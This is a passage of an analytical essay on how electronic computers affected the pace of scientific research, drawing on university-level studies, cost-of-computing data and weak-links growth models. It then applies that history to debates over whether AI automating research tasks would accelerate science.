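Calculation-heavy subfields gained researchers as well as papers. Ten years on, the average number of authors per subfield at a university had risen by about 1.5 more in calculation-heavy physical sciences than in other physical sciences. In the social sciences, the difference was 0.4. The 650,000 papers average only about half a paper per subfield per university each year, so 1.5 extra authors is a large increase, even though the physical sciences were above that average by the 1960s.

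Output per researcher may therefore have risen much less than 15%, or not at all. The additional authors could have been new staff, people who changed subject, or extra collaborators on the same papers. If a computer attracted people to a subfield by making it more productive, the extra papers are still an effect of the computer. But a university that put more researchers into numerical analysis may have had fewer for other subfields. Aldighieri and Malpassi found no decline in the less numerical subfields, which suggests that such shifts within a university were not the main cause.

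Moves between universities are harder to rule out. If a physicist left a university without a computer for one that had just installed a machine, her papers would count as a gain at the new university and a loss at the old one. American science as a whole would gain only what the machine added to her work. The economists accept that the national effect would be smaller if many people moved for this reason.

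The small number of papers per subfield is also a problem because the economists calculate percentage changes from logarithms, and zero has no logarithm. Researchers usually leave out years with no papers or add one to every count, and with so few papers either choice can change the result noticeably. The economists do not say in the paper which method they used.

Years in which a subfield published nothing probably distort the results on breadth. Aldighieri and Malpassi report that computers raised the number of topics per paper by up to 0.37 in the level comparison. But they recorded zero topics per paper for years without publications, so a university that started publishing in a new subfield would seem to have broader papers. When they compared individual papers instead, those that mentioned computers covered only about 1% more topics.

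### Money and computers

Federal spending on American science grew rapidly in these years, and a university that could win money for a computer could often win money for research too. The economists note that universities often paid for their machines through equipment grants, donations or special appeals rather than from general research budgets. This weakens the link between computers and other funding but does not remove it, because a manufacturer or a government agency may have preferred universities that were already expanding.

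Funding is a serious problem for the level comparison. The gap comparison accounts for money that helped all subfields, but not for money that went mainly to the mathematical ones. New York University, for example, got its first computer through the Atomic Energy Commission, which also had reason to pay for physicists. A new contract with the commission could have raised physics output with or without the computer.

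Aldighieri and Malpassi reply that any other cause would have to follow the pattern of calculation in 1940–44. They also account for nationwide changes in each subfield, such as a general rise in physics spending. Funding could still explain part of the gap, but only if universities got their computers at about the same time as unusually large funding for their own mathematical subfields. That was a realistic possibility during the Cold War, so the gap figures, though the best available estimates, may be somewhat too high.

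### Why a standard method gives the opposite answer

For many years, economists analysed data like these with a *two-way fixed effects* regression, which allows for permanent differences between universities and for changes that affect all of them in the same year. This method implies that universities published about two fewer papers mentioning computers per year after they got a computer. Two newer methods both estimate an increase of 5.4 papers per year.

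The result reverses because the older method also compares universities that have just installed a computer with universities that already have one. Suppose an early university publishes 10 computer papers a year when a later one installs its computer, and 20 a year five years afterwards. Over the same five years, the later university goes from 0 to 5. Its computer has led to 5 more papers a year, but the early university has gained 10, so the comparison gives an effect of 5 − 10 = −5. The regression treats the early university's growth as the normal trend, although much of it comes from that university's own computer.

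The newer methods use only universities without a computer as the comparison group. This explanation is convincing, because computers are unlikely to have made people write fewer papers about using computers, and the raw counts clearly rise. But it also means that the study's conclusions depend on the choice of method. The economists repeated their main analyses with another of the newer methods and got similar results.

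### Citations and discoveries

The economists also tried other measures, because a discovery may take one paper or fifty, and people may cite a useful computer program more often than an important new fact. One is a *disruption score*, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. Computer papers were often useful, but they scored the same as other papers, so by this measure they were no more likely to replace earlier work.

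The economists also found no clear difference in how often patents cited computer papers, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true number of citations could be more than double the average or well below it.

### Access to a machine, not the loss of a job

All these comparisons measure the effect of a university getting its first electronic computer. The data do not record how many human computers the university employed or whether they lost their jobs. Many academics did their own arithmetic, as crystallographers did, or gave it to students, so the machine relieved them of a task without eliminating their jobs.

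The estimates therefore combine three effects. Some researchers finished the same calculations sooner, some no longer needed a paid assistant, and some took up problems they could not have attempted before. The shift to simulation and the interest in dormant work suggest that new problems were an important part of the gain, but the study cannot separate the three effects. It also cannot show what would have happened if universities had kept all their human computers and bought electronic ones as well.

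### More computing for people who already had it

*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) examined more recent research and instead used variation in how much computing each project received. It studied XSEDE, an NSF-funded network of supercomputers that researchers could apply to use. An expert committee first judged how much computing a project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so staff then reduced the amounts by a formula. On average, projects received 90% of what the committee had recommended.

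The formula used only the recommended amount and the share of the project's funding that came from the NSF. Among projects that were alike in both, the size of the cut depended largely on how busy the machines were, which was close to random. Differences in funding are therefore less likely to explain the results of this design than those of the comparison of universities.

The study covered 711 projects that applied between 2015 and 2022 and led to at least one paper. Projects that received 10 percentage points more of the computing they needed published about 15% more papers, or about one more than the average of 6.4. For the average project, 10 points is about 11% more computing, so papers increased by more than computing did. One possible reason is that an unfinished simulation may produce nothing worth publishing.

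These projects had applied for a supercomputer because they needed one, and several researchers told Boudou and McKeon that their universities' machines were too small. Calculation was therefore probably what limited their work. The result shows how much computing helps in such cases, but it is weak evidence of how much it helps an average research project.

The extra computing also led people to newer and less popular topics. Their papers appeared in journals of the same quality but received fewer citations, whereas citations had risen at the universities of the 1950s and 1960s. Boudou and McKeon think the papers were cited less because fewer people worked on their topics, not because they were worse. The first university computers may have raised citations because many of the problems they could solve were already well known, so other scientists were ready to use the answers.

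## Cheap calculation and the pace of science as a whole

Universities that installed an electronic computer published more than universities still waiting for one. If computers helped all of science in this way, the effect might appear in national figures. Two such figures are productivity growth, which partly reflects what science contributes to the economy, and research productivity, the growth per unit of research effort. Neither shows a lasting rise after calculation became cheap.

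### The price of calculation

The longest record of the cost of calculation is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist Nordhaus (2007). He put people and 253 devices on a single scale, where a person calculating by hand scores one. That person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. One of his formulas uses seven additions for every multiplication, so the person's average operation takes (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or about 16 seconds. The formula also gives a higher score to machines that handle longer numbers or have more memory. For later computers he used standard test programs.

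Nordhaus's estimate of the speed of hand calculation comes partly from an adding-machine company, which reported in 1909 that a clerk needed nine minutes to add up some figures by hand and a minute and a half with its machine. The company wanted to sell machines, but Nordhaus also ran his own tests. Skilled people could keep up with machines for a long time. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion averaged 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds.

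Combining several different tests into one scale could produce large errors, so a colleague of Nordhaus checked the scale by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. In this direct test, the computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times on the combined scale.

The table shows the typical machine of each period. The last column shows how long a person would have to work to buy as much calculation as someone could do by hand in a million seconds (278 hours).

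| Period | Speed (person = 1) | Work time that pays for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 1 | 278 hours |
| Late 19th century | 6 | 53 hours |
| 1900–39 | 18 | 31 hours |
| 1940–49 | 1,670 | 3 hours |
| 1950–59 | 118,000 | 4 minutes |
| 1960–69 | 2.9 million | 10 seconds |
| 1970–79 | 75 million | 0.14 seconds |
| 2000–06 | 839 billion | 30 billionths of a second |

The trend changed sharply around 1944. The typical machine of the 1940s was over 90 times as fast as its predecessors, but the cost of calculation fell only about tenfold, because the early electronic machines were expensive. From 1945 to 1980, the cost fell by about 31% a year, or roughly 400,000-fold in all.

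These figures leave out software, so they exaggerate how much cheaper it became to solve a new problem. Eckert's work on the Moon, for example, took eight years but only several hundred hours of machine time. However, Nordhaus points out that many modern calculations were impossible at any price a century ago, and the cost of those fell even more than his figures show.

### Steady growth and falling research productivity

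Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US economic growth at about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Output per hour of work has grown less steadily. In official US figures, it grew by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, about half as fast until the mid-1990s, nearly 3% again for about a decade, and then about half as fast until 2019. The first fast period began before businesses had electronic computers and ended soon after the last of the main research universities installed one.

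Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after productivity growth weakened in the mid-2000s, and that the decline did not slow until the mid-2010s. Slower progress in computing therefore does not explain the most recent slowdown in productivity growth.

Computers had their clearest effect on national productivity figures in the late 1990s. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite studies that credit information technology with nearly all of that period's growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and equipment do not explain. They also cite an estimate that it contributed over a third of all productivity improvement since 1974. But much of this gain came from computers in offices, shops and factories,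 so it is weak evidence about research. Productivity is also an imperfect measure of science, because a better theory of the Moon's motion adds almost nothing to output per hour, and a useful discovery may take decades to reach a factory.

Research productivity has clearly fallen. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. If growth stays at 2% a year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved. The paper reports rising effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of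 ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity is falling by about 6.8% a year.

This result depends on treating every doubling as the same amount of progress. Doubling a chip with 2,000 components adds 2,000, while doubling one with a billion adds a billion. Measured by components added per researcher, research productivity rose enormously. Percentages make sense for explaining economic growth, which economists also measure in percentages, but they are not obviously the right way to count discoveries. Another objection is that one line of research may become harder while scientists find easier problems elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues partly answer this by studying many products and firms, and they report the same decline in all of them.

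### What a steady record can hide

Nobody can observe how the same decades of science would have gone without computers. Suppose research productivity would have halved over twenty years without them, and that computers left it 30% higher than it would otherwise have been. It would have ended at 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 of its starting level. Anyone looking at the record would see the 35% fall but not the 30% gain from computers.

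A one-time rise in output is also hard to see in growth rates. The largest gain in the university study was 31% more papers, in the fields that relied most on calculation. If all of science had gained that much over the nineteen years when universities got their first computers, output would have grown by an extra 1.4% a year and then returned to its old growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that global research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year. If it grew by 4% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, computers would have temporarily raised output growth from about 4% to 5.4%. Changes in government funding could easily have hidden this.

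The steady record is better evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one. Doubling the pace of all research in twenty years would have added about 3.5 percentage points to its annual growth rate. The productivity figures show no sign of a change that large, even allowing for a delay of a decade or two.

### How much of research was calculation?

Perhaps calculation was too small a part of research for its cost to matter much. The largest American computing groups described so far were at the Mathematical Tables Project, the Army's ballistics laboratory, Langley and Los Alamos. Their human computers would have numbered fewer than 1,100 even if all of them had been working at the same time.

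The United States had tens of thousands of researchers by then. If there were 50,000, these human computers made up about 2% of the research workforce, and eliminating the labor of calculation would have sped up research by about 2%. This count leaves out observatories, companies and many smaller groups. But even if there were five times as many human computers, they would have made up only about 10% of the workforce, and research would have sped up by about 11%. Many of those counted worked on firing tables or had jobs created to relieve unemployment, so their work was not really part of research.

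The number of human computers does not include the time that scientists spent on their own arithmetic, which in crystallography was a great deal. The results from universities suggest a larger calculation share. Running the time-saving formula backwards, with free calculation, gives

*s* = 1 − 1/speed-up.

A gain of 31% matches a calculation share of about 24%, and a gain of 17% matches about 15%. These figures are illustrative and hold only if the computer caused the whole gain, papers measure the pace of research, and scientists kept working on the same kinds of problem. Some of the gain came from new problems, so the true shares were probably lower.

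Even if calculation had taken up 20% of scientists' working time, faster calculation could have made science at most 1.25 times as fast. A machine ten times as fast as a person would already have come close to that limit. The first electronic machines would therefore have brought nearly all the benefit, and the enormous fall in the cost of computing after 1960 would have added almost nothing.

This fits the national record fairly well, but not weather forecasting, which kept improving for decades as forecasters found uses for more computing. The small share of research work spent on calculation explains why computers did little to speed up the research people were already doing, but not how much science gained from work that became possible only with computers.

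### Weak links

A scientist may be able to use extra calculation to make up for having fewer measurements, but the time-saving formula assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a more flexible model of the US economy, in which the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, more calculation is useless without more of everything else. At σ = 1 or above, enough calculation could raise output without limit. Jones and Tonetti use values between 0 and 1, which make the tasks weak links, meaning that all of them are necessary and plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another.

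Suppose that calculation, *C*, has a weight of 20% and everything else, *R*, has a weight of 80%. At σ = 0.5, the model becomes

output = 1 / (0.2/*C* + 0.8/*R*).

If *C* and *R* both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much calculation, with *R* unchanged, raises output to 1/(0.02 + 0.8) = 1.22. If calculation is free and unlimited, 0.2/*C* shrinks to zero and output reaches its maximum of 1/0.8 = 1.25.

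With other values of σ, the limit when a task of weight *w* becomes free is

(1/(1 − *w*))^*p*, where *p* = σ/(1 − σ).

This limit assumes that the work put into the other tasks stays the same. But the people who used to calculate may move to those tasks, as some of Langley's human computers did. If labour is the only input and a fifth of it went into calculation, the other tasks could have 1.25 times as much labour, and every limit would rise by the same factor.

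| σ | Limit if other inputs stay fixed | Limit if the freed labour moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 3.05 |
| 1 | None | None |

At σ = 0, the last column matches the time-saving formula, which also assumes that people use the time they save. The large differences between the rows show that the results depend heavily on σ.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, relying mainly on studies of how easily businesses can substitute machines for labour. One review suggests an average of 0.3, and two recent papers give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ for individual tasks should be lower than these figures, because businesses can also replace labour by giving machines new tasks. Their model uses the same σ for research, but nobody can check this from the studies, because they cover the production of goods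 and services.

Their other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment. If σ is below 1, the share going to something should fall as it becomes plentiful. In the example with σ = 0.5, ten times as much calculation reduces its share of the value from 20% to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. The actual share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. The recent fall supports a σ below 1. The earlier rise is consistent with this because businesses were also using computers for more tasks.

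The six cases suggest that weak links are common in research too. Boeing calculated airflow faster but did not develop its next airliner sooner, and protein crystallographers with fast computers still had to find suitable heavy atoms. Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, a common step in solving many equations at once. A computer can do it almost instantly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

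### Switching to a machine and improving it

In the model, businesses switch a task from people to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper. If the machine's cost falls smoothly, the two methods cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines usually improve faster than people.

Suppose an office pays human computers $100 for a table that would cost $143 by machine. If the machine price falls by 30% a year, it reaches $100 after one year and the office switches. The office saves nothing at first, but the table costs $70 a year later and $49 the year after that, while human computers would still charge about $100.

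Comrie's first changes at the almanac office were close to a smooth improvement, since his new methods were only about 20% cheaper than the old ones. The ENIAC, by contrast, brought a sudden jump in speed. Jones and Tonetti accept that such a jump produces an immediate gain.

Later improvements reduced the cost of calculation far more than the ENIAC did. In Nordhaus's figures, that cost relative to wages fell about tenfold between 1900–39 and the 1940s, then about another 80,000-fold by the 1970s. But if other tasks limit progress, making calculation cheaper brings less and less benefit. Once calculation is nearly free, science can gain much more only if machines take over other tasks or scientists find new uses for calculation.

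### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much this spread of machines to new tasks has mattered. They divide the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement).

The machines here include all equipment and buildings, not just computers. The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any other source of growth. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are approximately

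1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%,

with a small difference from rounding. Almost all the growth therefore came from machines improving faster than people.

The economists then imagine that machines had kept improving at the same rate after 1950 but never taken over another task. About a third of tasks had been automated by 1950, and 81% by 2023. Without this further automation, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth, because the tasks that still needed people would have held back output however good the machines became at the rest.

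This helps explain how automation could have a large effect without speeding up growth. Growth may have stayed steady because machines kept taking over new tasks, and it would have slowed if they had stopped. But the 87% estimate covers all automation in business, including farm machinery and factory equipment, so it doesn't measure how much electronic computers contributed to science.

The estimate also rests on weak data. The economists had no historical count of automated tasks, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool built on a language model, to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different decades. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency.

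The result depends heavily on those answers. If tasks were automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the baseline could account for as much as 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of growth, leaving almost nothing that must have come from better machines. With ChatGPT's figures unchanged, the lost growth ranges from 57% at σ = 0.1 to 134% at σ = 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen at the higher value.

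The published figures have already changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, attributed around half of past growth to automation. The February abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave machines an improvement rate at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the baseline, which covers people and everything else. The March version compares machines with people alone and gives at least 3 points. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post, gives σ as 0.2. The March version warns that its numbers may change, so 87% is best read as a sign that the spread of automation could have mattered a great deal.

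The model is also limited by its fixed list of tasks. It represents a new method as a better way of doing an old task, as when a tractor replaces a plough pulled by an ox. This works for a computer that solves the same equations as a person, but less well for simulation, which gave scientists something new to do, or for programming, which nobody had needed to do before. In the model, adding a task that every project needs can reduce output. Programming had a similar effect on some projects, because it took up part of the time that the machine saved.

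### Exponentially more computing for steady gains

Scientists may also need ever larger increases in computing power to make the same amount of progress. Weather forecasts became useful about one day further ahead each time forecasters' computing power grew a hundredfold. Thompson and colleagues looked for this pattern in five areas: chess, Go, weather forecasting, predicting protein shapes, and oil exploration.

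Chess shows why the need for computing can grow so fast. A program looks at possible moves, then at the possible replies, and so on. If each position allows ten moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means checking a million, which takes a hundred times as much computing.

Thompson and colleagues estimate how much a tenfold increase in computing improved results in each area.

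| Area | Gain from ten times as much computing |
| --- | --- |
| Chess | 242 points on the Elo scale of playing strength |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Three-day weather forecasts | One-third of a degree |
| Protein shapes | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale |
| BP's oil wells | Success rate up 43 percentage points |

If the cost of computing falls exponentially, gains like these produce steady progress but no acceleration. At the rate Nordhaus found for 1945 to 1980, calculation became ten times cheaper about every six years, so a chess programmer with a fixed budget would have gained about 242 points in each six-year period. Steady gains can also look like a slowdown when measured in percentages, since an increase of 10 is a 10% rise from 100 but only a 5% rise from 200.

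Part of this pattern comes from the scale used. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one of winning. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of beating a previously equal opponent by about four. Measured by odds, chess programs also improved exponentially, though more slowly than their computing power. Forecast errors cannot fall below zero, and a score for protein shapes cannot rise above 100, so progress on those scales must eventually slow even if the science keeps advancing.

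Computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the differences in performance across the five areas, including 88% in chess. Computing may not have caused that much of the improvement, because programs, data and computers all improved over the same years. A programmer with a bigger computer may also have had a better method. The researchers chose areas that depend on computing, so the results are a poor guide to research that depends mainly on experiments.

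This pattern explains steady progress in weather forecasting much better than the small share of effort that went into calculation does. Both explanations apply to science as a whole. Researchers in most fields spent too little of their effort on calculation to gain much from cheaper arithmetic, and the fields that could always use more computing needed exponential growth in it to improve steadily.

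### Harder problems

The oil figures suggest another possibility, that computers helped scientists keep up with problems that were getting harder. Without more computing, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year, because companies had already drilled the easiest wells. Each tenfold increase in computing raised the rate by 43 points, so BP needed about ten times as much computing every three years just to maintain it. Someone looking only at the success rate could conclude that computers hadn't helped.

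Something similar may have happened across science. Bloom and colleagues' figures for research productivity already include the help that computers gave, so the decline they found would presumably have been steeper without computers. But keeping up Moore's Law, which made the machines cheaper, took ever more researchers, some of whom could have worked on other problems.

This explanation is hard to test with national figures, because steady figures are consistent with any benefit from computers if problems became harder by the same amount. Comparing universities in the same years avoids much of this difficulty. Problems were getting harder for scientists both with and without a computer, so the difference between the two groups gives some idea of how much the computer helped.

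That difference was too small to offset the decline for long. If research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, the rate found for computer chips, a gain of 31% would make up for about four years of decline, and a gain of 15% for only two. Productivity may have fallen more slowly in other fields, but a single gain of this size could not have offset a decline lasting several decades. Computers could have done so only if they kept making researchers more productive long after the first machines arrived. This seems to have happened in some fields, such as weather forecasting and crystallography, but the university comparison ends in 1970 and cannot show how common it was.

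## What the precedent implies for AI doing researchers' work

Electronic computers replaced nearly all human computers, but the national record shows no lasting acceleration afterwards. This suggests a four-step argument about AI.

1. Earlier research tools brought no visible acceleration in science as a whole.
2. AI might be different, because those tools helped researchers and AI could replace them.
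3. But electronic computers also replaced people who did research work, and science as a whole still did not visibly accelerate.
4. Replacing people is therefore not enough, by itself, to make science accelerate.

Most of these steps come from *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk magazine between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu about economic growth. Clancy pointed out that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers had each transformed the economy while American growth stayed at about 2% a year. Besiroglu replied that none of these technologies could fully substitute for human labour, whereas advanced AI might. Clancy listed human computers, dockworkers and assembly-line workers as people whose work machines had taken over without speeding up growth. The four-step version is a reconstruction that applies their exchange to science and uses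 human computers as its only example.

Other writers use parts of this history for different purposes. Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future* discusses jobs and notes that NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber its human computers of the 1960s. Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri, in an essay for the OECD, mention that computers replaced statistical analysis by hand but not the people who did it. Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, both use the example of inverting a matrix, which concerns faster calculation rather than replacing workers.

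The argument disproves only the claim that replacing people is bound to speed up science. Human computers did one kind of task and made up a small share of American researchers. Even so, universities that got an electronic computer published more, especially in calculation-heavy subfields. If AI took over one task of similar size, this history would be a good guide to the result. But people who expect AI to transform science think it will take over much more of a researcher's job. They disagree with the sceptics mainly about how many tasks AI will do, how soon, and how much the tasks still left to people will slow science down.

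### How bottlenecks would limit AI

Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. In his matrix example, people still have to choose the problem. He thinks AI could well speed up economic growth, but expects large gains only once machines do the vast majority of tasks.

Benjamin Jones quantifies this idea for research with a model in which a laboratory divides a fixed budget among many tasks, all of them necessary. How much AI speeds up the laboratory's work depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are, and how strongly the other tasks hold back progress. He usually sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.5, which makes the tasks weak links. This value comes from a study of hundreds of fields that compared results from different combinations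 of people, not machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

He assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs take a third of research spending. If they all become *k* times as productive and people keep the same tasks, the pace of research rises by a factor of

1 / (2/3 + (1/3)/√*k*)².

At *k* = 100, research goes about twice as fast, and even at infinite *k* it goes only 2.25 times as fast. If the savings weren't spent on the remaining tasks, the limit would be 1.5.

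Laboratories also spend much of the money on buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators, which better software does not replace. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, the limit falls to 1.44. Jones thinks even this would matter a great deal. Raising growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times richer after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

The results change when AI takes over tasks that people do now. The next table shows how many times faster research would go if people currently do half of all tasks. Jones gives some of these figures, and the others follow from his formula.

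| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | Machines ten times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | No limit |

AI would speed up research more by taking over more tasks than by becoming extremely good at a few. To make research ten times as fast, it has to take over about half of people's tasks, however intelligent it is. But research could still accelerate dramatically despite bottlenecks, as the table also shows. If AI took over 90% of people's tasks, research could go 14 times as fast with machines only ten times as productive as now.

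These initial gains may shrink. If each advance makes the next one harder, research slows again. Jones also expects bottlenecks in the wider economy, because fast progress in one product, such as solar cells, does not make up for slow progress in others.

He supports a low σ with an example from his own field. He estimates that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute, yet economists' understanding has not improved at anything like that rate. But economics may not be a fair test, because a field that uses little of the available computing cannot gain much from having more. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How the computer transformed economics and didn't* describes how some of the field's most calculation-heavy methods declined in the 1980s, while many economists turned to natural experiments, which need little computing.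 Still, economists' choice of natural experiments suggests that calculation was not their main difficulty.

Particle physics is a better test because it uses an enormous amount of computing. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who found that computers transformed some of the field's key tasks, but that people still do a large share of the important work. The new tools also created new tasks for physicists.

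### Two projections of growth

Jones and Tonetti use their weak-links model to project how AI might affect the economy. In the model, machines help produce new ideas, which improve the machines, which then take over more tasks. The projections are partly Charles Jones's own work, so they are not independent support for his view.

In the first projection, AI continues the pattern of past automation in American business, where machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% in 2075. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than with steady growth.

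In the second projection, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the difference was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes a possible economy. Income becomes infinite only if machines eventually do every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth speeds up for a while and then falls to the slow rate at which people improve.

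In the first projection, growth follows nearly the same path for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3%. Growth figures would therefore give little early warning of an explosion.

The model also predicts surprisingly small gains from unlimited AI in a fixed part of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and infinitely productive machines doing all of that work would raise total output by less than 1%. If they did thinking work worth a third of output, the total would rise by less than a fifth. These calculations use σ = 0.3, the economists' preferred value. At σ = 0.75, the same unlimited thinking work would more than triple output, so the small gains depend on a low σ, an assumption nobody has tested well for AI.

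Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to this assumption. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than the economists allow. He gives their fastest projection for 2040 as 13%. The March version had nearly 10%, so the economists have probably revised it again.

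A more basic problem is that both projections take the speed of automation from history. The second assumes that the whole economy will automate as fast as one unusually fast industry has, but not that AI will automate tasks faster than any earlier technology. The projections are useful for working out what would happen if AI resembled past automation, but they cannot show whether it will.

### Why AI may not repeat the history

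Besiroglu's main reply to Clancy was that earlier machines automated small parts of production, and businesses had to make many expensive changes to use them. AI that could do everything a person can might take over many tasks at once. Engineers also had to design each earlier machine for its job, while developers can often make AI better at many tasks by training it with more computing power.

In Clancy's model, the pace of research depends on how quickly machines take over tasks. The model assumes that every research task is necessary and that people can retrain for the tasks machines cannot do. If machines take over half the tasks, twice as many people can work on each of the others, so research goes twice as fast. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year while the remaining tasks become 1% harder, the two effects cancel and progress stays steady. Clancy thinks this matches the twentieth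 century. Progress would accelerate if automation became much faster, or if machines took over every task.

An electronic computer could take over a worksheet but could not decide what to calculate. AI may also be able to choose the problem, form a hypothesis and plan an experiment. If so, Charles Jones's example of the matrix would no longer show a permanent limit, because a machine would both choose the calculation and do it. Jones allows for this, since his essay's underlying question is what happens if machines can do every task.

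Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, doubt that it will go that far. They describe AI as a tool that augments scientists rather than replaces them, by helping them search through huge numbers of possible combinations. They expect human judgement to remain indispensable for finding explanations and weighing trade-offs, especially where data are scarce. They may be right, but they assume this in their model, so the model cannot show that AI will never learn to do these things.

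AI may also take over the task that limits the pace of the work. Weather forecasters could not use their equations until machines did the calculating. If AI removes a similar bottleneck in another field, the gain could be large even if the task takes up a small share of people's time. Besiroglu expects investors to look for such tasks, because work that only people can do becomes more valuable as machines do the rest. Clancy replied that businesses have always had this incentive and have greatly increased their research spending, but growth has not risen.

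Besiroglu also argued that bottlenecks can delay an acceleration without preventing it. In Clancy's model, research goes ten times as fast when machines do 90% of the tasks, and 100 times as fast when they do 99%. Each of the last few tasks that machines take over adds more speed than the one before. The replacement of human computers is no guide to this late stage, because most research tasks still needed people afterwards.

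Clancy's strongest reason for doubt was that many small obstacles could add up. Patients need time to respond to a drug, robots may lack training data, and regulators have to approve the results. Besiroglu thought researchers could save time by running many experiments at once, designing them better and replacing some with simulations. But as Boeing found with its wings, simulations can replace many experiments without shortening the whole project.

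New machines also create work. Flanagan and colleagues describe synthetic biology laboratories where robots took over repetitive jobs such as measuring out liquids. Researchers then had to prepare and supervise the robots, and to check and standardise much more data. The robots also let them test more hypotheses, which added to this work. Junior researchers did most of the extra work, though it did little for their careers. Programming added to the work of early computer users in a similar way. Unlike a punched-card machine, AI might be able to do some of the extra work itself.

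At the start of the debate, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that, if AI could do most or all human tasks, growth would be at least ten times its past rate for a decade or more. Clancy gave the same outcome a 10 to 20% chance. By the end, Besiroglu thought anything between 25% and 75% was reasonable. None of these figures came from a calculation. Clancy did not think economic models could reliably predict anything so far outside past experience, and that doubt also limits how far readers can rely on the model of human computers and AI.

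### When AI works on AI

Better AI could help to develop its successor, whereas a better human computer could not make more human computers. Jones and Tonetti list Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek among the researchers who think growth could explode if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Engineers have long used computers to design and test the circuits of new ones, so feedback of this kind is not entirely new. The number of components on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the doublings did not speed up. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity for chips fell 6.8% a year, which means that each doubling took about 15% more research effort than the last. Even with computers to help, companies kept up the pace only by employing more researchers.

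AI could change this if it did nearly all the research. In the hypothetical example below, the first doubling of computing power takes 24 months. The number of human researchers stays the same, and each doubling needs 15% more effort than the one before. AI's research effort doubles whenever computing power doubles. People and AI cannot take over each other's tasks. The columns show how many months each doubling takes, depending on how much of the work AI does at the start.

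| Doubling | AI does none | AI does half | AI does 90% | AI does all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 27.6 | 20.7 | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| Third | 31.7 | 19.8 | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 36.5 | 20.5 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Fifth | 42.0 | 22.3 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

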